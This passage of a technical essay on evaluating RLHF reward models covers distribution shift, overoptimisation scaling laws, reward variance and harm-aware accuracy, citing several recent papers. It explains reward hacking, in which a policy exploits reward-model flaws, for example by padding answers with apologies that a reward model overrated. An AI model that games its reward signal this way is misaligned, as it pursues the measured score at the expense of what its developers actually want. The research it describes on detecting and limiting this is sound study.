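The policy in that example had the same 100 answers available throughout. Real training moves the policy towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from, so accuracy can fall even though r̂ doesn't change. Statisticians call this change in the data "distribution shift". In a case from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, and the policy then exploited this.

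*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited data may not solve the problem. If a network can't reproduce people's preferences exactly, training finds the scores that best match their preferences among the starting policy's answers. Other scores would generally be a better match for the answers the current policy gives.

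One example is a task in which the policy picks points on a plane and the reward model is a tiny neural network. The reward model ranked the starting policy's points accurately, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed. The true reward rose at first and then declined.

Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write:

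weight = [π_now(chosen) × π_now(rejected)] / [π_start(chosen) × π_start(rejected)]

If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write each of the two answers, the pair gets a weight of nine. In the toy task, three rounds of this reweighting brought the policy close to the best possible one without new labels.

The method also worked on a summarisation task judged by a gold reward model. Summaries from a language model with 1 billion parameters beat reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO and 73.6% after the corrected version. But it isn't clear that better weighting caused most of this gain. To keep the weights stable, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of nine into 1.002 and a weight of a million into 1.014. They also changed the KL penalty to keep each round's policy close to the previous round's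 policy instead of the starting one. In a comparison with one run per method, this change alone raised PPO's win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%.

A reward can stay accurate under distribution shift. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a reward with an answer key on 25,600 of a policy's own answers during training. The reward's estimates of the probability that an answer was correct were off by 7.4 percentage points on average, compared with 14.1 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. The gap between the reward and the truth did not grow as the policy changed, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. Even so, the better reward only partly translated into a better policy, because both rewards gave the policy almost no usable signal for some groups of answers.

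### How much optimisation a reward model can take

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured overoptimisation systematically in 2022, using the gold reward model described earlier. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimised one. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b × log d)

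The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. In both formulas, the gain rises and then falls, with the peak at d = a / (2b) for best-of-n. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. There was also weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or amount of training data. This is encouraging for evaluating reward models separately from policies, because measuring that loss requires no policy training. However, all these reward models had the same architecture and learned from the same gold model, so they may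 have made unusually similar kinds of errors.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation methods, since reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold score that a policy could reach at a given divergence, and had the same effect as stopping training early.

Methods that skip the reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve.

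Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat optimisation as choosing from many possible answers whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, then no method can gain more than:

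σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and a developer can't know which answers outside that set are good. The logarithm appears because even the best of m answers from a normal distribution is only about σ√(2 log m) above average. With p = 0.5, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the part of the limit that depends on the data by only 41%. The formula also suggests increasing the permitted divergence in proportion to log(pM), because permitting less would waste information in the data and permitting more would risk overoptimisation.

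To test the formula, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and recorded the highest gold score each reached in best-of-n, with n up to 8,192. A curve based on √(log M) explained 95% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. A curve based on log M fit almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest reward model with noisy labels, so the exact shape is uncertain. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M.

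Aouad and colleagues used the gold model to find the best n, which a developer without access to r* couldn't do. They also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed language model instead of training a policy, so the experiment leaves out most of the distribution shift. Results can differ once training begins. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, three reward models performed similarly in best-of-n, but the policies trained on two of them with PPO quickly got worse.

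### Reward variance

An accurate reward model can also be a bad teacher because the policy learns from it too slowly. Policy gradient methods make an answer more likely if it scores above the policy's current average and less likely if it scores below. In the simplest case, each answer y has its own adjustable number, a logit, and a higher logit makes the answer more likely. Training changes the logit at this rate:

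rate for y = π(y) × (r̂(y) − average r̂)

If all the common answers have nearly the same score, every rate is close to zero and the policy hardly changes. Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, the average squared distance between an answer's score and the policy's mean score for that prompt:

variance = average over y from π of (r̂(x, y) − average r̂)²

Suppose a policy answers the sky question equally often with the Rayleigh answer, the vague answer and the false answer about the ocean, and almost never with gibberish. Model C scores the three answers 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, and gibberish −1. It ranks all four correctly, but its reward variance is only 0.00007. Model D scores the three answers 0.9, −0.5 and 0.2, and gibberish also −1. It wrongly ranks the ocean answer above the vague one, but its reward variance is 0.33.

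Multiplying every score by 10 would multiply the variance by 100, so Razin and colleagues put reward models on the same scale before comparing them. Rescaling wouldn't help model C much, because nearly all of its range separates gibberish from everything else.

They prove that the training time needed to raise the policy's average reward by a set amount is at least proportional to:

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

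The average is over the training prompts and uses the starting policy's answers. The same limit applies whether one measures progress by r̂ or by r*. Model D's variance is about 4,900 times model C's, so C's minimum time is about 17 times as long, other things being equal. Low variance makes the gradient small, and the proof shows that it can't grow quickly from there. The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small training steps.

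The paper proves that, for policies with a separate logit for each answer, some perfectly accurate reward models improve the policy arbitrarily slowly, while some that rank almost every pair wrong improve it quickly because they give a very high score to one good answer. Which of two reward models works faster can also depend on the starting policy, since a reward model may give widely different scores to one policy's usual answers and nearly equal scores to another's.

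In the main experiment, the reward model ArmoRM served as the ground truth, and the policy was the language model Pythia-2.8B. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models, varying the share of prompts whose answer pairs were written by the policy itself. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, so that it was perfectly accurate but had low variance.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
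|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| *ArmoRM itself* | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. In the first two epochs (passes through the training prompts), even training directly on ArmoRM's scores worked less well than training on one of the imperfect models. The next table shows how well each measure predicted the gain in true reward after one epoch.

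| Measure | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy on the policy's answers | −0.28 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy on other answers | −0.51 | −0.54 |
| Average of the two accuracies | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 | 0.83 |

These correlations come from only six reward models, and the artificial, perfectly accurate one has a large influence. The Spearman correlations fit only one ranking of the six by gain in true reward, from highest to lowest: the 50% model, the 75% model, the 100% model, the 25% model, the perfectly accurate model and the 0% model. Without the artificial model, accuracy on the policy's answers and reward variance would have the same Spearman correlation with the gain, 0.60, because they rank the five trained models identically. The experiment confirms that low variance can cancel the benefit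 of perfect accuracy, but it doesn't show that, among ordinary reward models, variance predicts the gain better than accuracy on the policy's answers does.

High variance does not guarantee a better policy either. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy, and policies trained on it made the largest gains on its own scores. But because RM-Gemma-2B was inaccurate, these policies did not earn higher true reward than policies trained on other reward models.

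When Razin and colleagues trained a policy for longer with an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner than it did with ArmoRM and sometimes declined. An accurate reward model that improves the policy slowly may therefore be the better choice for a long training run.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Reward variance describes the scores as a whole. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues instead analyze how a wrong score for a particular answer affects training, starting from the same rule for how logits change.

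The best-known harmful error is scoring a bad answer above the best one, as model A does with the worst answer. A bad answer can also do harm if its score is only fairly high. If the policy already writes that answer often, training may make it even more common, and the policy may keep writing it for a long time before finding anything better.

An error is usually benign if the wrong score is below the policy's average, because training then makes the answer less common. The exception is when the answer is excellent and the policy ought to learn it. Errors on very rare answers are also benign, but only for a limited time, because the paper's proof requires the answer's starting probability to be exponentially smaller the longer training lasts. This is consistent with the first example, where strong optimisation reached an answer that the policy gave only 1% of the time.

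Some errors are beneficial because a mediocre answer can hold the policy back. Suppose the policy gives the Rayleigh answer 1% of the time, the vague answer 20%, and worthless answers otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The policy's average reward is −0.62. If r̂ equals r*, the logits of the two better answers grow at these rates:

Rayleigh: 0.01 × (1 + 0.62) = 0.016

vague: 0.20 × (0.8 + 0.62) = 0.284

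The vague answer's logit grows about 17 times as fast, only because the policy already gives this answer more often. Once the policy nearly always gives the vague answer, the average reward is close to 0.8, the Rayleigh answer is extremely rare, and both logits grow very slowly. Suppose instead that r̂ mistakenly scores the vague answer −1. The average reward falls to −0.98, the Rayleigh answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.020, and the vague answer's logit shrinks. The policy then moves directly toward the best answer.

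Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre answer can cause an arbitrarily long delay if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The proof covers a single prompt and assumes that training on one answer doesn't directly affect the logits of others. If the mediocre answer resembles the best one, learning it may help.

They also tried to reproduce the delay in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B. They gave it prompts with two constraints and counted an answer as correct only if it met both. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for meeting each constraint could lead the policy to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only fully correct answers sometimes taught it both. In other cases, the policy learned both only with partial rewards.

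### Harm-aware accuracy

Evaluators generally can't classify every error this way, because they don't know r*. They can identify mistakes that are unlikely to matter by comparing scores with V̄, the average score that r̂ gives to the starting policy's own answers to the prompt. Harm-aware accuracy counts an item as correct if ordinary accuracy does, or if every rejected answer scores below V̄:

harm-aware accuracy = share of items with max r̂(rejected) < max{ r̂(chosen), V̄ }

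Suppose V̄ is 2.0, the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected answer scores 1.5. Ordinary accuracy counts this ranking as a mistake, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because the rejected answer scores below V̄ and training would push the policy away from it anyway. If the rejected answer scored 2.5, both measures would count the ranking as a mistake.

Harm-aware accuracy can make a reward model look better than it is. In the same example, r̂ also rates the chosen answer below average. If that answer is much better than anything the policy usually writes, training would push the policy away from it, and harm-aware accuracy would not reflect that harm. A reward model that overrates the policy's usual answers could therefore get a very high score.

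Shang and colleagues tested harm-aware accuracy with 13 reward models and four language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They trained each language model on each reward model three times, 156 runs in total, and treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. Compared with ordinary accuracy, harm-aware accuracy usually correlated better with the gain in true reward, and picking the reward model that scored highest on it generally led to a policy closer in true reward to the best one available. Giving more weight to answers that the starting policy was likely to write didn't consistently help.

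All the correlations were below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, even a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.8, so the advantage of harm-aware accuracy could be small or partly due to chance. The tests on the four language models aren't independent, because they all use the same reward models and ground truth.

### Evaluating a reward model for a particular starting policy

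Accuracy still matters despite these results. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. Model A's 98% accuracy doesn't guarantee this. They also report that policies trained on more accurate reward models are usually less prone to reward hacking and tend to reach a given true reward while staying closer to the starting policy.

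Reward variance and harm-aware accuracy both depend on the starting policy, so the results undermine the idea of a single quality score that holds for every policy. A public leaderboard can't show this dependence unless it gives separate results for each starting policy.

Neither measure requires any policy training, but both require the starting policy. A developer could use it to generate ten answers to each of 1,000 training prompts, then score the same 10,000 answers with every candidate reward model. The scores give the reward variance and V̄ directly, and labeling some of the answers would also give on-policy accuracy.

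An evaluation of this kind can miss errors that become important later. Model A's reward variance would show no sign of a problem, and its harm-aware accuracy would still be 98%. A more direct check is to draw many answers from the starting policy and have people read only the ones that r̂ scores highest. With 300 samples, there would be a 95% chance of the worst answer appearing at the top. If the policy gave that answer only once in a million samples, the same check would need about 3 million samples per prompt. The check also can't find answers that become likely only after training has changed the policy.
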